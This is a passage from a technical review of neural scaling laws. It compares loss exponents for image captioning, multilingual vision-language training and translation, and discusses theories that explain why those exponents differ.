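Captions were nearly half as effective as text at reducing text loss, so they helped with text far more than text helped with captions. The shift term separately accounts for a reduction in loss of up to 0.42 from training on documents with images, so the rate of 1.34 does not mean that text is better training data for those documents than the documents themselves.

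With the law's published constants, training on 30 billion tokens of text before 25 billion tokens of captions lowers the caption loss by only about 0.001. Doubling the captions instead lowers it by about 0.04. The law predicted caption losses with a typical error of 0.008 in runs left out of the fit, including runs that switched to captions later and trained longer afterwards.

These rates apply to loss, but the models also needed plain text in training to keep their ability to handle it. When the group trained them only on captions after the switch, that ability collapsed.

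### What a larger model changes

Liew and colleagues accounted for model size N by adding a separate penalty, C/N^η, and replacing B with B/N^γ, so that the shift shrinks as the model grows. For captions, γ was 0.5, so a model four times as large gains half as much from specialising in captions. For text, γ was 0.02, which they treated as zero. When they fitted the formula without their largest model, which has 3.5 billion parameters, it still predicted that model's results.

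Increasing model size can sometimes lower caption loss further than training a smaller model on more captions. Under the law for the 300-million-parameter model, unlimited training on captions alone would bring the loss down to 1.392 − 0.501, or 0.89. A 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.87 after about 25 billion caption tokens. The 0.89 figure is an extrapolation, but the comparison suggests that the smaller model's size was becoming the main limit.

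The group then fixed the total budget at 56 billion tokens, about 45% of them captions, and varied only the point in training at which it introduced the captions. It calls mixing them in from the start "early fusion" and adding them after the text "late fusion".

| Parameters | When captions entered | Caption loss | Text loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | From the start | 1.149 | 3.41 |
| 300 million | After all the text | 0.990 | 6.31 |
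| 1 billion | From the start | 0.966 | 3.03 |
| 1 billion | After all the text | 0.871 | 5.85 |

Saving the captions for the end of training, rather than mixing them in from the start, lowered the caption loss by 0.159 in the smaller model but only 0.095 in the larger one. To reach the same loss, models trained on mixed data would have needed about 39 billion more caption tokens at the smaller size and 23 billion more at the larger one.

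The lower caption loss did not clearly improve results on three tests of visual understanding. These models had not learned to follow instructions, so for two of the tests the group turned each possible answer into a statement and checked which one the model assigned the highest probability given the image. On MME, which asks yes-or-no questions about images, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 70.6% with early fusion and 68.4% with late fusion. On GQA, which also asks questions about images, it scored 41.3% with early fusion and 42.1% with late fusion.

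Across the fusion schedules, the correlation between caption loss and MME score was −0.20 for the smaller model and +0.20 for the larger one. For GQA, it was +0.37 for the smaller model and −0.40 for the larger one. These inconsistent signs suggest that caption loss has no reliable relation to either score. Scores tended to improve when a larger model lowered both caption and text loss, so Liew and colleagues suggest that answering questions about pictures needs both visual and language skills, and they prefer early fusion for this reason. But they did not score the captions, so late fusion could still have produced better ones.

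### Covering more languages with the same data

*Centurio* (Geigle, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) tested how many languages a vision-language model needs in training, starting from a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and a pretrained image encoder. The researchers machine-translated English training examples to vary the languages while keeping the total amount of data fixed. In the main comparison, half of the translatable data stayed in English and the rest was split equally among the other languages.

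The table shows how often the models captioned XM3600 images in the requested language, with languages grouped by how much data exists for them.

| Languages in training | Very scarce data (such as Maori) | Moderate data | Abundant data (such as German) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.2% | 0.1% | 6.2% |
| English and 6 with abundant data | 39.1% | 82.2% | 99.1% |
| English and 99 others | 72.9% | 95.4% | 98.2% |

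Training on six other languages raised the share of captions in the correct language from 0.1% to 82.2% for languages with moderate data, none of which were in the training mix. A model can therefore learn to answer in the requested language without examples in that language. Spravil's models were trained on captions in only two languages, which may be too few to learn this.

But writing in the right language did not make the models better at the tasks. On tests where the output language did not matter, the average score for languages with moderate data was 36.3% after English-only training and 36.4% after training with the six languages. It rose to 40.5% only when the moderate-data languages were added to the training mix. In the widest mix, each of the 99 languages had only about 3,000 examples, yet performance in English and the other well-resourced languages fell only a little.

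Model size is an unreliable substitute for this training. Geigle and colleagues also tested public models and found that the share of captions in the correct language rose from 13% with the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL to 90% with the 7-billion-parameter version. In the PALO family, it fell from 72% with the 7-billion-parameter model to 60% with the 13-billion-parameter one.

CIDEr scores can differ widely between studies, even for the same model on the same benchmark. Pixtral-12B scored 71.1 on English XM3600 captions in Spravil's evaluation but only 26.5 in Geigle's. Differences in prompts and scoring may explain the gap, so CIDEr scores are a sound basis for comparing models only within one study.

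For answering questions about pictures, a larger model can make up for more of the missing data. Viveiros, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *TowerVision*, trained models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on top of language models that already handled many languages. They tested them on ALM-Bench, which asks questions about images from many cultures, and report these average accuracies outside English:

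| Image-text training data | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 67.1% | 81.1% |
| English and other languages | 81.1% | 85.2% |

The larger model trained on only English image data matched the smaller one trained on multilingual data. The benefit of the multilingual data shrank from 14 percentage points in the smaller model to about 4 in the larger one. Part of that benefit had little to do with language, because the multilingual data also raised English accuracy by 6 to 8 points. That data included many questions about local culture, which the benchmark tests.

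The group also compared training on 10 languages with training on all 20 languages and dialects its models support, using the same amount of data. On the added languages, the 9-billion-parameter model trained without them scored 76.3%, slightly above the 2-billion-parameter model trained with them, which scored 75.4%. English accuracy was 13 to 16 points higher with the added languages, a surprisingly large gain that makes it doubtful that language coverage was the only change.

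The stage of training matters too. Geigle and colleagues found that making half of the pre-training captions multilingual raised scores for most groups of languages, by 6 points in one low-resource group. Viveiros and colleagues found little or no benefit from multilingual captions in their first training stage. This may be because they trained only the small connector between the image encoder and the language model in that stage, whereas Geigle and colleagues also updated the language model.

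Most developers have much less choice about coverage. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) reports that many models nominally support more than 100 languages through their text encoders, but their image-text training often covers far fewer. Web data are also uneven. In the language counts from *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), English accounts for 35.4% of pages, Telugu 0.036% and Maori 0.001%. At those rates, a billion examples would include only about 10,000 in Maori.

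### How much parallel text translation needs

Language models can often translate without being deliberately trained to, which suggests that separate text in each language might be enough for them to learn. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* by removing documents that contained more than one language. They trained 1.35-billion-parameter models from scratch on English and either French, German or Spanish, with 60 billion tokens of web text in each language.

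The bilingual documents made up only about 2% of the text. About 14% of these documents were parallel, with the same content in both languages, and 72% mixed languages without translating. The group trained more models, putting back just one of these two types in each. The first column below averages six translation directions, and the other two describe a sample of translations from English to German.

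| Training text | Average BLEU | Output in German | BLEU when the output was German |
|---|---|---|---|
| All web text | 22.3 | 86.6% | 17.4 |
| No bilingual documents | 9.8 | 43.6% | 7.7 |
| Parallel documents put back | 20.2 | 89.7% | 17.8 |
| Mixed-language documents put back | 12.4 | 45.2% | 6.2 |

Parallel documents made up only about 0.3% of the text, but restoring them doubled the BLEU score. Without them, the models often copied the English instead of translating it, much as Spravil's models defaulted to English or German. A prefix might reduce the copying, but it would not fix the whole problem, because the German translations the models did produce were also much worse. They often kept the main point of a sentence but lost details, such as "immediately".

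Other tasks needed much less parallel text. Removing the bilingual documents lowered the average score on one cross-lingual question-answering test from 30.4 to 27.5 and slightly raised it on another. Without those documents, the models' internal representations matched equivalent sentences across languages almost as well, but individual words less well. Shao and colleagues suggest that text in separate languages is enough to learn broad meaning, but that accurate translation also needs examples that link the words. They trained only one model size, and a larger model might need fewer of these examples.

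It is hard to create a training set with no translations. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) trained a model without deliberately including any parallel text, then searched the training data for sentences that matched across languages. The average match rate ranged from 0.24% for Chinese and Indonesian to 1.61% for English and Spanish. When a large model seems to translate without supervision, some of its ability may come from such accidental examples.

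A model can also forget what it learned from parallel text. In *Just Go Parallel* (2025), translation ability disappeared at later checkpoints when all the parallel text came at the start of training. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) reports a better result from a similar order. Its models trained first on whole documents joined to their translations, then on ordinary text. They did better at both translation and general language tasks than models trained only on ordinary text with the same total training budget. Using whole documents, and many more of them, may have made the learning last longer.

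An existing language model can learn to translate from relatively little parallel text. Zhu, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *Extrapolating Large Language Models to Non-English by Aligning Languages*, fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a mainly English model, on translations between English and six other languages. They modelled the translation score S, out of 100, as

S(X) = 100 − a × (gX)^b

where X is the number of translation examples, g is the language's similarity to English, and b is a negative exponent. Because they fitted a and b separately for each language, g only rescales a, so the fits do not test whether similarity to English matters.

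One model for all six languages averaged 82.1 on COMET with 50,000 sentence pairs per language and 84.2 with 200,000. Quadrupling the data cut the distance to 100 from 17.9 to 15.8, which implies a power-law exponent of about −0.09. At that rate, halving the distance would take more than 2,000 times as much data, so early examples help far more than later ones. For Chinese, Zhu and colleagues also found parallel text far more efficient than continued pre-training on Chinese text alone.

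Developers of specialised translation models still use much more parallel text. *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) reports continued pre-training on about 1 billion parallel tokens and 100 million tokens of ordinary text for most of the languages listed. The Khmer data had only 72 million parallel tokens and about 1 billion tokens of ordinary text. These amounts depended partly on what text was available, so they do not show how much parallel text a model needs.

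## Why the exponents may differ

Some causes change the true exponent, which is the power at which the reducible loss falls as one quantity grows and nothing else limits the model. Others change only the loss floor, the multiplier, or the count of parameters and tokens, but they still affect the fitted exponent because the formula doesn't account for them. Differences in training are often of this second kind. Theories of scaling mostly try to explain the true exponent.

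### The dimension of the data

Data usually vary in far fewer ways than their raw size suggests. A photograph may have a million pixels, but photographs of one chair taken from every direction at a fixed distance differ in only two ways, the camera's horizontal and vertical angles. The number of independent ways the data can vary is the intrinsic dimension, d, and the set of all possible examples is the data manifold.

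Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that a network with N parameters divides this manifold into about N regions and fits a simple function in each. If a region has width s, then N is proportional to s^−d, so s shrinks as N^(−1/d). A straight-line approximation within a region has an error proportional to s², and the loss grows with the square of that error. The loss above the floor therefore falls as s⁴:

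L − E ∝ N^(−4/d)

The size exponent α is then about 4/d. Halving the reducible loss takes four times as many parameters when d = 8 (α = 0.5) and about 1,000 times as many when d = 40 (α = 0.1).

When Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to copy random networks with 2 to 19 inputs, 4/α closely matched the dimension d they measured inside the trained networks. The match was also fairly good for simple image classifiers. It was worse for language, where Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but the dimension measured in a GPT-2 model was at least 90. This does not refute the theory, because Sharma and Kaplan treat 4/d as a minimum for α, but it leaves the exponent for text unexplained.

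The mismatch is probably larger than it looks. The theory describes the loss above the floor, while 0.076 describes the whole loss. Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34, fitted with a floor, implies a dimension of only 12. The measured dimension is also uncertain, because the method becomes unreliable above about 20 and gave only about 7 for the tokens of a single passage.

In one experiment, Sharma and Kaplan trained networks on the sum of two unrelated functions, one with three inputs and one with six. The exponent was close to that of the six-input function alone, because the harder part accounts for most of the remaining loss as the network grows. Captioning also has two parts, reading the picture and choosing the words. If choosing the words is harder, captions should have about the same exponent as text, which is what Shukor and colleagues found.

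### Which resource is scarce

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to dataset size and added a case in which the exponent does not depend on the data. When data are scarce relative to model size, each new example fills a gap in the manifold, and the exponent again depends on d. They call this resolution-limited scaling. When a model of fixed size already has plenty of data, more data only reduces the random differences between training samples. The gap between the loss and that model's limit then shrinks in proportion to 1/D, an exponent of 1, which they call variance-limited scaling.

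According to *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024), both kinds of exponent always occur together in regression models. The exponent for the scarce resource depends on the data, while the exponent for any resource in ample supply is 1.

The data exponent for a single task can change within one experiment. Bansal and colleagues found an exponent of 0.285 for translation while data were scarce, but when they fitted only their largest datasets, the gap between the loss and its limit shrank as 1/D, where D is the dataset size, which is an exponent of 1. A single power law fitted to both ranges would give an exponent between the two. This change may explain why Liew and colleagues found an exponent as high as 0.894 for captions, since they fitted it to models with 300 million parameters, but they did not test this explanation. Their formula also assigns part of the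 improvement to a separate shift term, so their exponent is hard to compare with an ordinary data exponent.

Bahri and colleagues found that changing the image dataset or adding noise to the images strongly affected the exponent, while merging the classes that a model had to tell apart did not. Translation seems to behave differently, since Bansal and colleagues found that random errors in the input sentences left the exponent unchanged.

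Back-translation also changes the source sentences, but it did lower the exponent. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because its errors are systematic. With enough data, a model can in principle average out random errors, such as the replaced characters and deleted words in their experiments. A back-translation model that always mistranslates "dog" repeats the mistake in every sentence about dogs, so more examples may only reinforce it.

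### How often a model needs each skill

Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a network learns separate skills, starting with the ones it needs most often. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−a, with a greater than 1. A model with room for n skills learns the n most common, and its remaining loss is the total frequency of the rest, which falls as n^−(a−1). If each skill takes the same number of parameters, the size exponent is a − 1.

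The simplest version also predicts the data exponent. If a model has to see a skill a fixed number of times to learn it, it learns about D^(1/a) skills from D tokens, and the data exponent is (a − 1)/a. A size exponent of 0.35 then implies a data exponent of 0.26. Hoffmann's published value of 0.285 is close to this, but Epoch AI's corrected value of 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02, is much too high to fit the prediction.

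### How much a network can represent at once

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue that the skill-frequency account makes the wrong assumption about how models store information. A language model has at most a few thousand dimensions to represent more than 50,000 tokens, so it assigns them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. In a space with m dimensions, the average squared overlap between many spread-out directions is about 1/m. If the loss comes mainly from interference caused by this overlap, it should also fall as 1/m.

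They tested this with a small model that had to reproduce lists of up to 10,240 features through a much narrower layer, using a training setting to control the amount of overlap. With little overlap, the exponent depended on how often each feature occurred, as in the skill-frequency account. With strong overlap, the loss fell as about 1/m for many different frequency patterns, and the exponent rose clearly above 1 only when a few features were far more common than the rest. In four families of public language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the fitted exponent for width was 0.91 ± 0.04.

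Comparing this with α requires knowing how the width m grows with model size. Liu and colleagues estimate that the number of parameters in Hoffmann's models grows as m^2.52, so a loss proportional to 1/m would give α = 0.40. If a developer only widened the layers, parameters would grow as m² and α would be 0.5. If width and depth grew in proportion, α would be 0.33. Two captioning studies could therefore report different size exponents just because they enlarged their models differently.

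The evidence for this mechanism in real language models comes mostly from the final layer, which turns vectors into token probabilities. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that measurements of this layer do not identify what causes the loss to scale in the rest of the network. It suggests testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when width or feature statistics change. Liu and colleagues did not study scaling with data.

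### Exponents calculated from the text itself

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct prediction, starting from two measurable properties of a text. The correlation between tokens n positions apart weakens as n^−r, and the uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, falls towards its limit as n^−u.

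With D training tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about D^(−1/2). A correlation at distance n stands out from the noise only if n^−r is larger than that, so the model can learn to use context up to a distance of about D^(1/(2r)). If it quickly learns to use everything within that distance, the remaining loss depends only on how far it can look back:

L − E ∝ D^(−u/(2r))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT models, u was 0.325 and r was 0.88, which gives a data exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, u was 0.265 and r was 0.94, which gives an exponent of 0.141. Transformers trained from scratch on each collection improved at rates consistent with these predictions.

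This result is impressive because nothing in the formula comes from fitting how the loss falls as data increase. But Cagnetta and colleagues had to estimate u from the losses of trained models, since counting every possible context would be impractical. They fitted those losses without subtracting a floor, so their exponents are more comparable to Kaplan's 0.095 than to Hoffmann's 0.285. Their datasets were also small enough that the useful context was only a few tens of tokens.

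*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives a neural scaling law from Zipf's law, the rule that a word's frequency falls as a power of its rank. It first derives how the vocabulary and then the information in a text grow with length, and then reaches the scaling law under further assumptions. The argument explains why there should be a power law but does not determine the exponents.

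### What the theories predict for the three tasks

The experiments behind these theories used artificial data, image classifiers and ordinary text. The table applies the theories to tasks the researchers did not test.

| What sets the exponent | Captions | Translation | New language after English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension of the data | Same as text if wording is the harder part | Higher than text if the source sentence leaves few ways to continue | Same as from scratch if English does not change the dimension |
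| Frequency of skills | Different if rare skills account for more or less of the loss | Different for the same reason | Same as from scratch if English supplies an equal share of common and rare skills |
| Superposition (size only) | Same as text | Same as text | Same as from scratch |
| Correlations in the text (data only) | No prediction until someone measures correlations between pictures and words | No prediction until someone measures correlations between source and target words | Same as from scratch, because the statistics of the language are the same |

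Zheng and colleagues found almost identical compute exponents whether models learned Chinese from scratch or after English. This result fits the last column but doesn't show which theory is right. Ghorbani's translation experiments are more informative because the same models had different size exponents depending on whether the German test sentences were originally written in German or translated into it. Superposition alone would not predict this difference, but theories based on the data allow it.

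Shukor's size exponents for captions (0.311) and text (0.308) are nearly equal, which is consistent with both superposition and the idea that wording is the harder part of captioning. Khandelwal and colleagues found exponents of 0.50 for images and 0.34 for text in the same models, which counts against a universal size exponent. However, their image loss included generating pictures, so we can infer little from it about captions alone.

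### A pre-trained start

Counting only the new tokens in continued pre-training lowers the fitted data exponent without changing the true one. If the earlier training is worth H of those tokens, the data penalty B/(D + H)^β has a local exponent in D of

β × D/(D + H)

This could explain the whole drop in Zheng's data exponent, from 0.30 for models trained on Chinese from scratch to 0.20 for models first trained on English. The largest continued model needed 70 billion Chinese tokens to match one trained from scratch on 110 billion, so its English training replaced about 40 billion Chinese tokens. The formula then gives an exponent of 0.30 × 70/110, or 0.19. Zheng and colleagues report savings of 25% to 50% overall, for which the formula gives exponents of 0.23 to 0.15.

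A head start of this kind fades as new data accumulate but never becomes a disadvantage, so it can't explain why models trained from scratch overtook continued ones in Longpre's experiments, or why some of Hernandez's pre-trained models never caught up. Earlier training therefore seems to do harm in long runs, perhaps by lowering the true exponent or raising the floor. In the best law that Goffinet and colleagues found for French, earlier training can change both.

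Using the same formula for both tasks could make data look more important for captions than for a new language. In Liew's experiments, training on 30 billion text tokens helped captioning only as much as training on about 400 million caption tokens. After 25 billion caption tokens, ignoring that head start would lower the fitted exponent by less than 2%, compared with about a third for Chinese in Zheng's experiments. But this applies only to models that begin with text alone. Spravil and colleagues built their models from Florence-2, which had already learned to caption in English, so their head start on captions was probably large.

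### Small encoders and frozen layers

Spravil's largest models combine a small image encoder with a much larger decoder. If the encoder passes on too little information about a picture, a better decoder can't recover what is missing. Suppose the encoder and decoder each account for 0.5 of a reducible loss of 1.0, and the decoder's share falls with an exponent of 0.3. Making the decoder ten times larger reduces its share to 0.25 and the total to 0.75, so the exponent appears to be only 0.12. A fit that treated the encoder's 0.5 as part of the irreducible loss would give the decoder's exponent of 0.3.

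Ghorbani's translation law multiplies the effects of the encoder and decoder. Under this law, enlarging only the decoder gives a lower exponent for model size than enlarging both parts on the same task, even when the fit includes a floor on the loss. The law's close fit is the best evidence that uneven growth lowers the exponent.

The data exponent seems much less sensitive than the size exponent to the balance between encoder and decoder. Bansal and colleagues trained five translation models with between 2 and 28 layers in each part, and one data exponent fitted all of them. Only the constant that represents the model's capacity differed. An undersized encoder could therefore plausibly explain a low size exponent in captioning, but it is unlikely to explain an unusual data exponent.

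Freezing layers can change the fitted exponent when the fit uses total parameters instead of trained parameters. If the number of trained parameters grows only as the square root of the total, a true exponent of 0.3 in trained parameters appears as 0.15 in total parameters. Freezing could also change the true exponent, because the frozen part cannot learn new features. Cagnetta and colleagues expect methods with fixed features to scale worse on language, since they need far more examples as the useful context gets longer.

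Models with fixed features can still follow a power law, as Bahri and colleagues showed by training only a final layer on top of random features. It is unknown whether fixing the features changes the exponent for captions. Spravil and colleagues froze the decoder's own layers only in their two larger models, which also used a different decoder, so their runs don't isolate the effect of freezing.

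### Competition between kinds of data

The evidence that competition changes the true exponents is weak. Fernandes's and Khandelwal's laws each fitted quite different mixtures without changing the exponents, and Shukor's exponents varied across mixtures by less than their uncertainty.

Competition can still change a fitted exponent. In Liew's comparison of fusion schedules, going from 300 million to 1 billion parameters lowered the caption loss by 0.183 when captions were in the mixture from the start, but by only 0.120 when they came after all the text. Fitting a power law without a floor to each pair of losses would give size exponents of 0.14 and 0.11, respectively.

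In Liew's law, the gap comes from the shift term, which shrinks as the model grows and so hides part of the benefit of size. For text, by contrast, adding captions raises the loss by about the same amount at every model size, so the increase would appear in a fit as a higher loss floor. With 45% captions, the increase calculated from the published constants is no more than 0.06, which is too small to change the slope much.

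### Inputs that reveal much of the output

A picture makes its caption easier to predict, just as a source sentence does for its translation. The loss floor for captions is the uncertainty that remains given the picture, so it must be lower than the floor for the same captions without pictures. Even if nothing else changes, this lower floor makes the total loss fall more steeply on logarithmic axes.

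Shukor's results support this explanation, because most of the difference between text and captions disappeared once the formula included a floor. Bansal's experiment also supports it. Errors in the target sentences made the output harder to predict and raised the level at which the loss flattened, but left the data exponent unchanged.

Liew's results suggest that different loss floors don't fully explain why the exponents differ. Liew's formula has separate floors for captions (1.39) and text (3.24), and the data exponents still differ, at 0.894 for captions and 0.622 for text. Wu and colleagues also found that seeing the pictures helped more as compute increased. If a model keeps getting better at using its input, the input affects the rate of improvement as well as the floor.

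### Whether a multimodal model can scale faster than its parts

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, propose that the exponent of a model combining text and vision must lie between the exponents of the two separate models. It could then never exceed the larger one. They write the combined loss as

L = λL_text + (1 − λ)L_vision + Δ

where λ is the weight on text and Δ stands for interactions between the modalities. Each separate loss is a constant multiplied by powers of model size and data, with no floor. They give no proof and no new measurements.

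If Δ is zero, the claim holds because the exponent of a sum is the average of its parts' exponents, weighted by their shares of the loss, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. But Mohsin and colleagues do not specify Δ, and some forms of it break the limit. Suppose text, vision and interactions each contribute a third of the loss and fall with exponents of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The total then falls with an exponent of about 0.27, faster than either text or vision. This could happen if the modalities interfered with each other in small models and the interference faded as models grew, as Khandelwal and colleagues expect.

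Mohsin and colleagues also assume that vision improves more slowly than text at larger scales, which is the opposite of what Khandelwal's size exponents suggest. Shukor's measurements don't provide independent support for the limit. The slope of the average loss, 0.049, lies between the slopes for text and captions, but the slopes all come from the same jointly trained models, so the average had to lie between its parts. A proper test would compare mixed models with models trained on text alone and on images alone, over the same range of sizes. Even if the limit held, it would apply to the weighted average of the text and vision losses, so the caption loss alone could still fall faster.
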